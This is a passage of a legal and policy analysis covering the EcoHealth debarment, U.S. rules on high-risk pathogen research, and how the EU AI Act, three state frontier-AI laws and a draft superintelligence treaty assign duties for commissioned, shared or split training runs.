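On May 15, 2024, HHS suspended EcoHealth from federal grants and contracts and proposed to debar it, which means excluding it for a fixed period. Suspension required only "adequate evidence", in the words of an HHS memorandum quoted in *Organization at center of ‘lab leak theory’ suspended from federal funds*, by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know. HHS debarred EcoHealth on January 17, 2025. Its *Notice of Debarment of EcoHealth Alliance, Inc* (2025) sets the period at five years from the suspension, ending on May 14, 2029. The debarment applies across the executive branch unless an agency head grants a written exception.

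The legal ground for the debarment was broad, covering any cause "so serious or compelling in nature" that it affects an organisation's present responsibility. The House Oversight Committee's *HHS Formally Debars EcoHealth Alliance, Dr. Peter Daszak* lists the late report, unreported experiments and ignored government requests as key reasons. Under the federal debarment rules, the agency must prove the cause on the balance of probabilities. The organisation must then show that it is now responsible enough to keep receiving public money. HHS had already debarred the Wuhan institute in September 2023, so both EcoHealth and its contractor lost access to federal funds.

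HHS also suspended EcoHealth's president, Peter Daszak, and proposed to debar him. Its *Notice of Suspension and Proposed Debarment of Dr. Peter Daszak* (2024) attributed EcoHealth's conduct to him because he "participated in, knew of, or had reason to know of" it. Having reason to know is a much lower standard than the wilful blindness in *Global-Tech*, and a director can meet it by failing to notice an overdue report.

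None of these findings depends on where Covid-19 came from, which remains disputed. The House committee considers a laboratory incident the most likely origin. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) notes that others think the evidence points to wild or farmed animals. EcoHealth could have broken its reporting terms even if it had no connection to the pandemic, and proof of a laboratory origin would not by itself show that this grant had paid for the work. In April 2020, while reviewing allegations that the Wuhan institute had released the virus, NIH terminated the grant. It withdrew the termination within three months, and the auditors later found that it had not followed the proper procedure. The later sanctions, by contrast, relied on breaches of the grant's terms.

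### Executive Order 14292

President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, on May 5, 2025, one day before an earlier policy on risky pathogen research was due to take effect, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order directed officials to end federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" by foreign entities in "countries of concern", such as China, and in other countries without adequate oversight. It also directed them to end funding for other life-science research in those countries that could reasonably threaten public health or security. It called for suspending all other federally funded dangerous gain-of-function research, including work in the United States, until the government had a new policy.

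Section 7 of the order requires four terms in every federal life-science research grant or contract:

- The recipient agrees that its compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay.
- The recipient certifies that it does not "operate, participate in, or fund" certain dangerous research, including research in foreign countries, that does not comply with the order.
- The government may treat a recipient's violation as a violation by its employer or institution.
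- A recipient, employer or institution in violation may lose its current funding immediately and be ineligible for federal life-science grants for up to five years.

The first term helps the government bring claims under the False Claims Act, which lets it recover three times its losses, plus penalties, from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for payment. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard of the truth, so a university that signs without checking could be liable. The government could still lose, because the Supreme Court held in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) that calling a requirement a condition of payment does not settle whether it is material.

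The certification is not expressly limited to the project the grant supports. Suppose a university takes a federal grant for cancer research and uses a foundation's money to pay a laboratory abroad for a dangerous virus experiment. The wording would support a government argument that the university's certification is false, even though no federal money paid for the experiment. It would also support the university's reply that the certification covers only research that "does not comply with this order", and that the order's prohibitions concern federal funding.

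Under the third term, the agency may hold a university responsible for a professor's breach even if administrators did not know about it. The word "may" leaves the decision to the agency, which could spare a university that had good controls and reported the breach itself.

For research without federal funds, the order called for a strategy, due within 180 days, to "govern, limit, and track" dangerous work. If officials lacked the legal power to carry out the strategy, they had to propose legislation. The 180-day deadline passed in November 2025. A year later, Jones Day (2026) still described further rules on privately funded research as something for a working group to explore.

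### The policy of July 2026

The replacement policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 20, 2026), prohibits federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if serious harm to society could follow. The outcomes include making a pathogen more transmissible, making it resistant to treatment and recreating an extinct one. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called this the first explicit prohibition on such research, but the policy prohibits only funding it. Research that only might produce one of these outcomes can still get funding if an independent review body finds that it falls outside the prohibited category.

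Before applying, scientists must state in writing whether their project is in either category. An official at their institution must certify the application. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project is in neither category. If funded work later appears to meet the definition of dangerous research, the scientist must stop it immediately and tell the agency within 24 hours. These duties address weaknesses in the EcoHealth case, where NIH spent years trying to establish what had happened in one experiment.

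Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects that NIH had paused under its 2025 notices stay on hold until NIH sets its own requirements. The policy gave agencies 120 days, until November 17, to issue guidance to institutions, though another passage allows 180 days to implement the policy. Huxiu reports that about half of the 40 paused projects concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. NIH's current biosafety rules cover work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material, and the draft that NIH (2026) published in August would add naturally occurring human pathogens. Both versions bind institutions as a condition of their awards.

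Scientists disagree about the restrictions. Ebright told NPR that an accidental or deliberate release of one of these pathogens could cause a pandemic, as WBHM's *Trump restricts funding for ‘gain-of-function’ research* reports. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long supported stricter oversight, said that the July policy could prove too lax or too strict in practice, according to an article that Huxiu republished. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thinks it will discourage infectious-disease research in general. A vague definition matters more when the penalty is five years without funding, because a cautious university may give up lawful work to avoid the risk.

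### Where a funding test works and where it fails

A funding test produces records, because a grant has a named recipient, a budget and dated reports. NIH could therefore establish that a report was missing without sending investigators to Wuhan. An agency can also impose the sanction quickly, since suspending a grantee does not require a criminal trial. Duties that extend to subawards stop the main recipient from escaping responsibility by sending the work abroad. These advantages depend on somebody reading the records. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *The National Institutes of Health Did Not Receive 81 of 109 Required*, NIH was missing about three-quarters of the audit reports due from foreign grantees.

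The test's main weakness is private money. The July policy concedes in a footnote that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research in the United States would require a new statute. Its effect depends on where the money comes from and whether the institution also receives federal life-science funds:

| Source of money for a dangerous experiment | Position under the July policy |
|---|---|
| Federal grant | The government may not fund it |
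| Federal subaward to a foreign laboratory | The government may not fund it |
| Private money, at a university with federal life-science funds | Not prohibited, but the university must identify the work and report it every year |
| Private money, at a company with no federal funds | Not prohibited; the policy encourages equivalent oversight, and ignoring this may affect future eligibility for federal money |

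General grants cause a different problem, because money is interchangeable. If a university gets $5 million for running costs, it can spend that on salaries and use $5 million of its own income for the experiment, and no invoice would link the funder to the experiment. The policy reduces this problem by requiring universities to assess all their life-science research, whoever pays for it, and by treating money for building high-security laboratories as research funding. But the funder still has to trust the university to classify its own work.

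A scientist who loses a federal grant can also look for another funder, such as a foundation, a company or a foreign government. Debarment does not stop the research, and it has little effect on an organisation that never wanted federal money. EcoHealth relied heavily on government grants, and The Blaze now describes it as defunct, but a company with its own revenue could continue.

Congress has started to restrict some private money directly. The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act lets the Treasury prohibit certain American investments in foreign technology companies or require investors to report them, whether or not the investors receive public money. The Act already covers AI, and the National Law Review's *Treasury Proposes to Include Biotechnology as Prohibited Technology under COINS Act* (2026) reports that in October the Treasury proposed adding biotechnology,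 including work on certain dangerous agents and toxins. Because the Act concerns deals with foreign parties, it would not close the gap for privately funded experiments inside the United States.

These grant rules were not written for AI training, and the July policy generally does not cover purely computational research, so they apply to a restricted training run only by analogy. A government that pays for AI research, or donates computing power for it, could still copy several of the terms. It could require a grantee to stop and report if a model exceeded a set score on a test of dangerous abilities, much as EcoHealth had to report unexpected viral growth. It could apply the same duty to any cloud provider or partner lab the grantee paid, and require copies of the training logs before each payment so that a contractor abroad did not hold the only copy. These terms would work well for universities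 and small labs that depend on public money, but they would have little effect on a large company that pays for its own training runs. A general ban, such as the draft treaty's ban on some AI research, would therefore have to prohibit the work itself.

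## Who counts as the developer of a commissioned model

Grant terms apply to publicly funded work, but AI statutes apply regardless of who pays. The EU's AI Act and the California, New York and Illinois laws on the most powerful models place duties, such as assessing risks and reporting incidents, on a named role, but do not ban training. The EU calls this role the provider, and the three states call it the frontier developer. New York and Illinois come closest to a restricted act, because they forbid the largest developers from developing, deploying or operating such a model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file.

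When one firm orders a model and another trains it, the wording of each statute determines whether the developer's duties fall on either firm or both. They may fall on neither if the drafters did not consider commissioned work.

### The provider under the EU AI Act

Under article 3(3) of the AI Act, a provider is a person or body that develops a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges for the model. The words "has ... developed" settle most commissioned cases, because the firm that orders the model can't escape the definition by saying that somebody else built it. The words "or have trained" would have the same effect in an American criminal ban.

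The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the definition of "provider". Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* says that they are not binding, but that the Commission will base its enforcement on them. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* summarises their examples. If company B develops a model for company A, and A places it on the EU market, A is the provider. A remains the provider if it uploads the model to a hosting site. If several organisations build a model as a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator or the consortium itself, depending on the facts and the contracts.

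A supermarket chain that orders a language model and sells access under its own brand is a provider, even if it employs no machine-learning engineers. If the contract also lets the lab sell the same model under the lab's name, both companies are providers. This test is stricter than the one for a controller in data protection law, where influence over the work can be enough, because a provider must also bring the model to market.

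A model's training compute affects its provider's duties. The European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) uses 10²³ operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose. Above 10²⁵, the EU AI Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and its provider must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents.

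The guidelines have a separate test for modified models: a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. If a lab trained a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, for example, a customer would become a provider by adding more than 2 × 10²⁵ operations of further training. If the customer can't find out or estimate the original figure, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ for a model with systemic risk. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that a modifier is a provider only for its modifications, so it need not redo the original lab's paperwork.

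The one-third test is easy to apply, but it measures the amount of further training rather than how dangerous the resulting model is. A small amount of further training can remove a model's safeguards, while a large amount may only teach it another language, such as Finnish.

A person or company can become a provider without knowing or intending it, but fines depend on fault. If a provider of a general-purpose model breaks the rules intentionally or negligently, article 101 allows the Commission to fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

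### Models used only inside the company

A company that never places its model on the EU market does not meet the definition. Suppose a lab in Paris pays a contractor to train a very large model, then uses the model only to write code for its own experiments. The lab has had a model developed but has not supplied it to anyone. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, supports this reading. It treats a model as placed on the market when the provider builds the model into a product the provider sells, but makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

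The Commission could argue that the contractor is the provider instead, because delivering the weights to the lab for payment was the model's first supply for use in the EU. But the lab commissioned the model, and the contractor probably did not supply it under its own name or trademark. Treating the contractor as the provider would also fit badly with the Commission's example, in which the customer has the duties. Most likely, neither firm has a provider's duties for the model.

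Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, describe the EU AI Act as covering only systems and models connected to the EU market in one of a few listed ways, and they expect some firms to keep their technology outside those connections. This gap in coverage is narrower for AI systems, meaning finished applications, than for the models inside them. A company that puts a system into service for its own use in the EU can be the system's provider, so a commissioned tool for screening job applicants could face the Act's high-risk rules even if only the company uses it. An internal research assistant is unlikely to be on the high-risk list.

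The EU AI Act requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will take more than 10²⁵ operations to train, which can be before training ends. But the duty falls on a "provider", and a lab with no plan to release the model can say that it isn't one. Orrick notes that the guidelines barely cover the phase before a model reaches the market. This gap is serious because a model that is never put on sale can still attack outside computers or leak from a company's servers.

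### The three state laws

California's SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026. The statute, as archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as a person "who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". The person must also have used, or intend to use, enough computing power on the model to meet the law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which is ten times the EU's figure for systemic risk.

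Under California's law, a frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control it, that it controls, or that share a controlling owner with it. Every frontier developer must publish a basic report when it releases a model and must report serious safety incidents. Only large ones must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The law therefore covers internal use, which the EU Act largely leaves out, but only by large frontier developers.

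New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's client alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment brought the Act close to California's SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment replaced a computing-based definition of large developers with California's revenue test. The amending bill, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), also repeats California's wording on who has "trained" or "initiated" training.

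Illinois' SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, passed the state House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). The governor signed it on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. It goes further than the other two laws by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives January 1, 2027 as the effective date in both Illinois and New York.

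| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the role | A party that "develops" a model or "has" it "developed", and places it on the market under its own name | A person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model | Same wording as California | A person who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model |
| Training compute | 10²³ operations suggest a general-purpose model; more than 10²⁵ create a presumption of systemic risk | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ |
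| Revenue for extra duties | No threshold | More than $500 million | More than $500 million | More than $500 million |
| Affiliates' revenue | Not relevant to the role | Added together | Added together | Added together |
| Transfer of the model | Role depends on who first supplies it in the EU, and under whose name | No rule | A change of ownership requires a new disclosure statement | A change of ownership requires a new disclosure statement |

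### A large lab pays a small one

Suppose a lab with $5 billion in revenue pays an independent lab with $20 million in revenue to train a model using 2 × 10²⁶ operations and deliver the weights. Under the EU AI Act, the large lab becomes the provider when it releases the model in Europe under its own name. If it uses the model only internally, there may be no provider.

Under all three state laws, the small lab is a frontier developer because it trained the model. It is not a large frontier developer, because a contract for services does not by itself put it under the customer's control, so the two are not affiliates and their revenues are counted separately. If the small lab were the model's only developer, nobody would have to publish a risk framework for the model. The small lab would have to report safety incidents, but it would not face the laws' main civil penalties for failing to.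 Those penalties, which start at up to $1 million for a violation, apply only to large frontier developers. The lab might also not learn of an incident, since the model would be running on the customer's computers.

A regulator would therefore want to show that the large lab "initiated" the training. In ordinary English, a company that orders and pays for a training run has initiated it. But the word may concern timing rather than responsibility, because legislators had to cover developers that have started training a model but not finished. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* seems to read the word this way, describing the law as covering developers that "have or are in the process of training" a model.

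The rest of the California definition gives this narrower reading some support. "Has trained" matches "has used" the computing power, and "initiated" the training matches "intend" to use it, which suggests that the drafters were thinking of one company before and after a training run. The clause also creates another problem for the regulator, because "the person" must have used the computing power or intend to use it. The small lab would argue that it used the computing power itself and that its customer used only the resulting model.

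This argument would be weaker if the large lab had rented the machines itself and lent them to the contractor, or had specified the number of operations in the contract, because the lab would then have decided how much computing power to use and for what. The argument would be stronger if the lab had ordered a model with a certain score on a coding test and left the training to the contractor. New York's wording produces the same dispute. Illinois left out the words about what the person has used or intends to use, so its regulator needs to show only that the large lab initiated the training of a model above the threshold. No court appears to have interpreted any of these definitions.

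For most large labs the dispute would have little effect. A lab that has already trained a frontier model is a frontier developer, and with $5 billion in revenue it is a large one. Its framework must cover "the large frontier developer's frontier models", so the remaining issue is whether a commissioned model is one of the lab's own. A lab that ordered the model, paid for it and has the only copy of the weights could hardly deny that the model is its own. The definitions matter more for a rich newcomer, such as a bank that has never trained a frontier model and orders its first from a small lab.

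A bank that commissions a model might still become its developer later. All three laws count the computing used in the original training run together with that used in any later fine-tuning or other material modification "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". If the bank trains the model further on its own documents, it is training a frontier model, and the computing used in the original run arguably counts towards the bank's total. The bank would reply that it used only the small amount it added. That reply is reasonable in California and New York, where the laws refer to computing "the person has used". The same words keep a student who fine-tunes a downloaded frontier model from becoming a frontier developer.

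Owning shares in the small lab would change the result more reliably than a contract would. If the large lab owned 60% of the small one, the two would normally be affiliates, and their combined revenue of $5.02 billion would make the small lab itself a large frontier developer. The test is control, rather than the ownership share used in BIS's suspended 50% rule, so it could also cover a 40% shareholder that appoints most of the board. Steptoe says affiliates could include "major investors". None of the three laws defines control, but an investor with no say in the company's decisions should fall outside it.

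The state would have to prove that the large lab initiated the run. Disclosure statements in New York and Illinois help identify a developer's owners, since a privately held developer must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it. But the developer does not have to disclose in them whom it trained the model for. The Illinois auditor may learn more, because the audit must assess internal controls covering the developer's "employees, and its contractors". However, only a large frontier developer needs an auditor, so the audit will not uncover a company that commissioned a model but denies being its developer.

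### Two labs share a run

Suppose two unrelated labs train one model together, and each supplies 6 × 10²⁵ operations. The total is 1.2 × 10²⁶, so the model is a frontier model in all three states, though neither lab supplied enough computing power on its own.

In Europe, the consortium example would apply. If the two labs set up a joint company to release the model, that company would usually be the provider. If one lab coordinates the work and releases the model, that lab would be the provider. The contract gives the labs some freedom to choose who has the duties, and they could choose the weaker lab. But the Commission also looks at the facts, so a contract that names one lab as coordinator should not settle who the provider is if that lab does not coordinate the work.

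New York and Illinois define a "person" to include a joint venture and any "group of persons acting in concert", so the two labs in the shared run can count as one person that used 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. By the same reasoning, their revenues should be combined, so two labs with $300 million each would pass $500 million. The laws do not say this expressly, and the labs could answer that the revenue test adds up only affiliates' revenues and that working together does not by itself give two companies control of each other.

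Under the same definition, a customer and a contractor that plan the commissioned training run together could be acting in concert. The large lab's revenue would then count, and nobody would have to decide who initiated the work. An ordinary sale of services is less clearly concerted action, because the two sides want different things from it.

SB 53 does not define "person". If California's courts read the word to mean a single company, each lab could argue that it used only 6 × 10²⁵ operations and did not reach the threshold. That would defeat the purpose of counting by model, so a court might well look for a way to combine the labs' contributions. A joint company would make this easier, since it would be a single person that had trained the whole model. It might have no revenue of its own, in which case the extra duties would depend on whether either parent controlled it. Equal ownership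 leaves control unclear, much as it does under the headquarters test for chip exports.

SB 53 provides a way to fix this. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It must consider how easily an outsider can verify who the law covers.

### A lab sells the weights before release

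In the third arrangement, a lab trains a model that nobody ordered, using 2 × 10²⁶ operations. The lab decides not to release it and sells the weights and all its rights in the model to another company, which puts the model on sale six months later.

Under the Commission's guidelines, an upstream company that first makes a model available to a downstream company on the EU market is the provider, even if the public first sees the model under the downstream company's name. If both companies are in Texas and only the downstream company sells in the EU, neither fits the definition well. The upstream company developed the model but did not bring it to the EU, while the downstream company brought it to the EU but neither developed it nor had it developed.

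The guidelines partly fill this gap. If the original developer has clearly excluded the EU, and a later company builds the model into a system and sells it there, the Commission treats the later company as the model's provider. The buyer also becomes a provider if it trains the model further and passes the one-third threshold. A buyer that did neither could object that treating it as a provider reads the Act too broadly, but the Commission could answer that the Act is meant to make somebody responsible for each model on the European market.

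The state laws define a frontier developer by training. The seller remains one after the sale because it "has trained" a frontier model. The buyer is not one unless it has itself trained a frontier model or initiated the training of one, even though it now decides who can use the model it bought.

The sale may count as a deployment, which means making a model available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". If so, the seller must publish its report by the time of the sale. But deployment excludes supplying a model mainly so that the recipient can develop or evaluate it. If the buyer planned to continue training the model, the seller could argue that it had not deployed it. The buyer might then release the finished model without being a frontier developer, and nobody would have to publish a report.

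Incident reporting raises a similar problem. A frontier developer must report incidents involving "its frontier models", but a developer that has sold all its rights to a model can say the model is no longer its own. It would also probably be the last to know about an incident at the buyer's data centre.

Under the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, a company that received full intellectual property rights in a frontier model, with the seller keeping none, took over the seller's duties as a large developer. The 2026 amendment replaced the whole article and dropped that rule. When ownership of a model changes, the amended law requires only that large frontier developers renew their disclosure statement, and Illinois has the same requirement. The state therefore learns of the sale, but the buyer does not become a large frontier developer as a result.

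The older rule was better suited to sales. It required a complete transfer, so it would not have applied to a commissioned model if the contractor kept some rights, such as permission to reuse the code. A legislature could combine the two approaches by placing the duties on anyone who trains a frontier model, has one trained, or takes over control of its weights.

### Choosing a lighter role

Yew and colleagues use the word "avoision" for conduct between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion that keeps to the letter of a law but defeats its purpose. To qualify for their taxonomy of avoision under the AI Act, a practice must also save the company money or benefit it in some other way.

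Some companies may try to stay outside the Act's scope entirely. Others may claim one of its exemptions, such as the one for scientific research. A third group may accept that the Act applies but try to fit their product or their own role into a less demanding category. The provider has more duties than an importer, a distributor or a deployer (a company that uses a system in its work), which gives a company a reason to arrange its business so that another company is the provider.

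Under article 25 of the EU AI Act, a deployer or distributor becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it or changes its purpose so that it becomes high-risk. For general-purpose models, the Commission relies on the one-third test instead. Yew and colleagues compare such categories with the American vehicle rules under which Chrysler designed a car to qualify as a light truck and so face easier environmental standards. A company that limited its further training to stay just under the one-third threshold would be doing something similar.

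The incentive exists, but its size is hard to estimate. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance can cost as much as €400,000 for a system or add 17% to development costs. That might change a small firm's plans, but a lab spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a model is more likely to worry about delay, publicity and fines. Yew and colleagues also acknowledge that few cases of companies behaving this way under the Act have been documented so far, so they rely largely on examples from other industries. Their taxonomy identifies where the wording leaves room for such behaviour but doesn't measure how common it is.

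Under the Act's definition, a company can't become a mere customer by hiring a contractor to build its model, since it still "has" the model "developed". Keeping the model off the market is a more effective way to stay outside the provider's duties, and it may involve no avoision. A lab that wants a model only for its own research would have kept it internal even without the Act.

### One training run divided among several firms

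A threshold based on computing power can fail if a customer divides one training run among several cloud accounts or contractors, so that each handles only part of it. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, call this "compute structuring", after the practice of splitting a large bank payment into smaller ones to avoid a report to the authorities.

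All four laws add up the computing that went into a model, and none resets the count when a developer opens a new cloud account. Suppose three firms each perform 4 × 10²⁵ operations towards one model. Each firm's part is 40% of the American threshold, but the total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ exceeds it. The state laws expressly include later fine-tuning. The European Commission's guidelines likewise treat later work by the provider, or on its behalf, as part of the same model's lifecycle. The export rule on rented chips, by contrast, adds up computing power by site, not by model.

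Adding up the three firms' computing does not settle who the developer is. None of them trained a frontier model alone, and each may honestly believe that it worked on a small one. Only the customer is connected to every part. This is a strong reason to read "initiated" as covering the party that orders a run, because otherwise a model could exceed the threshold without having any frontier developer. The EU Act avoids this problem if the customer releases the model, since the customer plainly had it developed.

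Someone also has to discover that the parts belong together. Seferis and Fist conclude that detection is "probably both feasible and practical". They propose that cloud providers record each customer's chip count, usage time and network traffic, then report large jobs to one another or to a central body, which could look for jobs that fit together. Providers would not have to read customers' code or data, and could identify customers by code number instead of name.

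The conclusion assumes that fewer than ten cloud companies could host the largest training runs, and that all of them would have to check their customers' identities and share reports. Seferis and Fist say that providers already collect most of the technical information but share it only in part. They see agreement between countries as the main obstacle, and treaties that limit training compute need the same cooperation. They also don't promise to stop every divided training run. They assume that a developer wants to finish a model within about 18 months, and count detection as a success if avoiding it would stretch the work to three years or more, by which time the model would be out of date.

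These assumptions are plausible for a developer that rents all its machines from large cloud companies, but weaker for a lab that trains partly in its own data centre, where no outside provider sends a report. Identity checks may also miss a commissioned run. If a customer hires three real companies and each rents machines in its own name, the records show three unrelated clients. To connect them, a regulator would need to know who each company was working for.

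None of the state laws yet requires a contractor to report who ordered a model, but New York may be able to add the requirement without a new statute. Its amended Act lets the office that administers it consider additional reporting requirements to "facilitate safety and transparency". The office could ask every frontier developer to name the party that ordered a model. To catch a training run divided among several firms, it would also have to reach firms whose own share was below the threshold, and those firms could object that the Act does not cover them.

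## States that act through companies or other states

Unlike the AI statutes, which place duties on companies, a treaty places them on states. A government that had promised not to train very large models could pay a company abroad to train one, or arrange for a friendly government to host the work. No treaty in force limits the size of a training run, so the best text for determining who would be responsible is a draft.

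*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence (ASI), defined as AI so capable that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who work at the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published the draft in November 2025 and a version under the same title in the proceedings of the IASEAI conference in July 2026. They concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

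### Limits on training and research

The United States and China would at first be the only members of the draft's Executive Council, which governs the agreement. A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate inspections. The limits on training depend on the number of operations:

- Above 10²⁴, training is prohibited.
- For further training of models that existed before the agreement, the prohibition starts at 10²³.
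- Between 10²² and the prohibited level, training needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Below 10²², anyone may train without approval.

The prohibited level of training compute is a hundredth of the threshold in the California, New York and Illinois laws. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in 2025, took three times the prohibited level to train. At the chip speeds they assume, 1,000 Nvidia H100s would reach that level in about 12 days. Members must also keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared and monitored facility.

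Article VIII of the draft restricts research that would bring ASI closer or make the agreement harder to verify. This includes research on better methods for training general-purpose models, methods for training outside monitored facilities, and more efficient AI chips. The Coalition Technical Body would classify such research as "Controlled", which may continue under monitoring, or "Banned". Applied work, such as medical diagnosis, stays unrestricted as long as it does not advance general abilities.

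### Runs outside a member's borders

A member state's defence ministry might pay a company in a non-member country to train a model with 5 × 10²⁴ operations. Under article IV of the draft, a member may not "conduct" such a training run or permit "any entity within its jurisdiction" to conduct one. But the company is outside the member's territory, and the ministry has only provided funding, which article IV does not mention.

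Article I is wider, because it bars a member from developing ASI, or seeking to develop it, "by any means", which includes paying somebody else to do it. The ministry would deny that it wanted ASI, but article II partly deals with that denial. Development that breaks the limits in article IV without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". The accusing state therefore does not have to prove what the ministry intended, which is often the hardest part of a case against a principal.

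The ministry can also argue that a run in a non-member country breaks no limit, because a treaty binds only the states that join it, and that the assumption therefore never applies. This reading is weak because the ordinary rules for interpreting treaties require a tribunal to read the words in light of the treaty's purpose, and a ban that a member could escape by paying a foreign company would achieve very little. The tribunal could take "limits" to mean the numbers in article IV, wherever the run takes place, though the drafters could have settled the point with one sentence.

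The position is less clear when the money is private. If a company in a member state pays for the same run without the government's involvement, the government has not sought to develop anything. Article I also forbids members to "permit activities that materially advance toward ASI as described in this Agreement". The payment might be such an activity, and the government could have stopped it. But "as described in this Agreement" refers to article IV, which describes carrying out a run, not paying for one.

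Unlike the ban on training, the ban on research has a clause against assistance. Under article VIII(4), members must not assist or encourage Banned Research, including by funding, procuring, hosting or supervising it, or by providing controlled chips. A ministry that paid for banned experiments in a non-member country would plainly breach this clause. The drafters explain that they listed so many activities in case a project is split between countries, such as when a company in one country hires an employee in a second, who operates chips in a third.

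The article is narrower than that explanation suggests. Article VIII(4) binds "Parties", meaning states. Article VIII(3) requires each member to prevent Banned Research "by any entity within its jurisdiction", but this does not clearly cover a company that pays for research elsewhere. Article IX similarly requires penalties for "domestic" researchers and organisations that conduct restricted research, but does not mention citizens who do so abroad. A very large run that uses only published methods also might not count as research.

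The drafters could have modeled a general clause on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids nuclear-armed members to "assist, encourage, or induce" other states to make nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues quote this clause and argue that it would not be enough for ASI, because nobody can be allowed to build it. Their Article I instead requires members to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures against development in non-member countries. MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, notes that members need not enforce the ban on non-signatories themselves. But a member can leave other states' measures alone and still fund the lab those states are trying to stop. The drafters should have included both this duty and a ban on assistance like the nuclear treaty's.

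A second version of the treaty, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, draws the same distinction between research and training. Its Article VIII forbids members to fund banned research, while Article IV forbids them only to conduct training runs or permit them within their jurisdiction.

Other parts of the draft make a foreign run harder to arrange. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to non-members, and anyone who rents chips in a member state uses a monitored facility, so the funder would have to find chips already outside the agreement. If it finds them, article XII lets members respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, cyber or military action to disable the hardware. Cyber or military action would fall on the country that hosts the chips, even if the money and the idea came from elsewhere.

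### Instructions, direction or control

General international law would fill some of these gaps. The main text is *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), usually called the Articles on State Responsibility, by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. Although the articles are not a treaty, courts accept many of them as statements of customary law, which binds states even if they have not signed a treaty.

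Under article 8, the conduct of a private party, such as a company, counts as the state's own if that party is in fact acting on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control, "in carrying out the conduct". If the defence ministry tells the foreign company to carry out a run of 5 × 10²⁴ operations, and the company does so, the state has conducted the run. The state has directly breached article IV of the draft, because the promise not to conduct such runs has no territorial limit.

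The state must be linked to the particular act. According to the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), a state's ownership of a company is not enough by itself to make the company's conduct the state's. A lab that a government owns outright can therefore act on its own account, whereas ownership is decisive for a subsidiary under the US headquarters test for chips. If a ministry orders a model below the limit and the company keeps training past it, attribution under the commentary depends on whether the excess was incidental to the job or clearly went beyond it.

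A ministry will seldom leave written instructions for a prohibited run, so the accusing state will usually have to show that the accused state controlled the company. In three cases about armed groups, international courts disagreed about how much control is needed. Those cases can be applied to AI companies only by analogy.

### Nicaragua and the contras

In the early 1980s the United States supported the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court for disputes between states. Nicaragua argued, among other things, that the United States was responsible for killings and other abuses by the contras.

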